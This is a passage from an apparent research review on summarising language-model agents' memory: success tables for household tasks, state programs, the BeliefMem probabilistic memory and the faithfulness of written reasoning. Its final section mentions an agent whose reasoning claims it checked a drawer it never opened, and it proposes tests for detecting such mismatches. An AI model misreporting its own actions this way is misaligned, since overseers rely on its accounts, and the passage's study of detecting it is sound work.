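| Pick and place | 47 | 100% | 96% | −71% | 94% |
| Look in light | 19 | 95% | 100% | −17% | 95% |
| Clean and place | 46 | 74% | 72% | −53% | 67% |
| Heat and place | 27 | 74% | 85% | −69% | 63% |
| Cool and place | 34 | 76% | 74% | −70% | 59% |
| Two objects | 29 | 90% | 86% | −7% | 83% |
| Lifespan | 12 | 100% | 92% | −48% | 92% |
| Forces | 12 | 42% | 75% | +5% | 33% |
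| Classification | 16 | 50% | 44% | −57% | 50% |
| Genetics | 12 | 67% | 83% | −38% | 58% |

The household percentages imply that the agent completed 171 of 202 tasks with the full transcript, 170 with the programs and 154 with the running summaries. The summaries evidently left out or distorted something the agent needed, although readers might have found them clear. Comparing task success is a useful way to measure errors in a model-written summary because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the text, but it detects only errors that affect success.

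The scores for single families are less reliable. In Forces, the success rate of the agent with the full transcript ranged from 42% to 92% across runs. Averaged over three runs and all families, the success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher with the programs than with the full transcript (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 5.3).

The researchers also tested ACON, an existing method that improves the instructions for the running summary by trial and error. It scored 83% on "cool and place" but 25% on "heat and place". The comparison may be uneven, because several of ACON's six household scores, including these two, are impossible with the stated numbers of tasks. All six would be possible with 12 tasks per family.

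### What a state program tells a user

For "pick and place", the program records the agent's location, the containers it has searched, the target object's location, what the agent is holding and the current phase of the task. Other programs record whether an object is clean or hot, or how far an experiment has progressed. A programmer can read these lists to learn what the agent has to remember.

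They also show what the agent can't remember. If the program stores which cupboards the agent has searched but not what was in them, the agent can't later go back for a knife it saw in one. Beyond memory, the program doesn't explain the rest of the agent's policy, which is how the language model chooses an action from the state.

The program describes the agent that uses it, which may act differently from the agent with the full transcript. With this in mind, Chittepu and colleagues considered requiring the two agents to act alike, or to succeed equally often, but rejected both criteria as too strict. They accept an agent that searches a kitchen from right to left instead of left to right if it finds the mug as often. Their looser test allows shorter states, but a user who wants to predict the original agent would learn only which information is enough for success. The pruned Pong machine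 had the same limitation.

In Forces and "two objects", the programs kept something close to a list of recent events, and the agent's input hardly shrank. A reader gains little from such a program. The search may have missed a better one, or these tasks may require most of the recent past, and the results don't show which. The researchers did not report testing any of the programs with users.

### Memories that keep more than one answer

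The household programs record definite facts, such as "drawer 2 searched". That is enough when observations are accurate, but when they are ambiguous, storing them as definite facts can keep an agent from correcting a mistake. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose calls to an online service time out several times. If the agent stores "the service has failed", it will avoid the service and never find out that the problem was a temporary limit on requests.

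Their system, BeliefMem, stores both explanations, each with its own probability. When new evidence supports an explanation, its probability rises from $p$ to

$$p' = \min\big(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the strength of the evidence, from 0 to 1. When the agent looks something up, it gets all the stored explanations with their probabilities. Liao and colleagues report that BeliefMem had the best average performance among the memory systems they compared, both in ALFWorld and on questions about long conversations.

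A memory of this kind seems to provide the epistemic features a summary needs, but users could misread its numbers, which don't have to add up to 1. Suppose that each timeout supports both "failed" and "temporarily limited" with a strength of 0.4, so that both values are 0.4 after the first timeout and 0.92 after the fifth. A user would reasonably read the first value as "almost certainly failed", which contradicts the second. The values are described as measures of evidence, not true posterior probabilities, so a summary could say that both explanations are well supported and leave out the numbers.

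The values can also be too low. When an observation supports a rival explanation, BeliefMem lowers the first explanation's probability to 0.25. Applied literally to the tiger problem, this rule would give the left a probability of 0.25 after two growls from the left and one from the right, when the correct probability is 0.85. A summary should therefore present the memory's contents as the agent's stored evidence, not as the probability that something is true.

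### Written reasoning as evidence of belief

A summary could report an agent's beliefs by quoting its written reasoning. For example, if the agent writes "the mug is probably in the cupboard" and then opens the cupboard, the summary could quote that sentence. However, the written reasoning may be incomplete or may not be what led to the action.

Chittepu and colleagues found that their agent's text referred explicitly to a small core of the fields in its state. When they hid groups of fields from the agent, its success rate fell significantly for seven of the eight groups, by up to 36 percentage points, so it seems to have depended on more fields than it mentioned. They also point out that the 2025 StateAct paper, whose method has an agent write down its goal and state at every step, did not test whether that description could replace the transcript.

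Okcu and colleagues' results suggest that writing may bring an agent's actions closer to its beliefs, but the text could still describe those beliefs wrongly. In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) treats how well a language model's explanations match its decisions as a research problem separate from summarising a policy.

Researchers need fewer tools to test a written belief than a decoded one, because they can edit the text directly. They could change "the cupboard is still unsearched" to "I have already searched the cupboard" and rerun the next step. If the agent opens the cupboard anyway, that sentence was probably not guiding it. A second test would change the record of the search but not the reasoning, to see which one the agent follows.

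Reasoning text also changes which errors a summary is likely to contain. SySLLM's logs contain no reasons, so the language model has to supply them and may get them wrong. The transcript of a language-model agent includes the agent's own reasoning, which a model summarising it may repeat as fact. If the agent wrote that it had checked a drawer it never opened, the summary should attribute the claim to the agent and note that its recorded actions contradict it. This is easier if the log keeps observations, reasoning and actions in separate fields.
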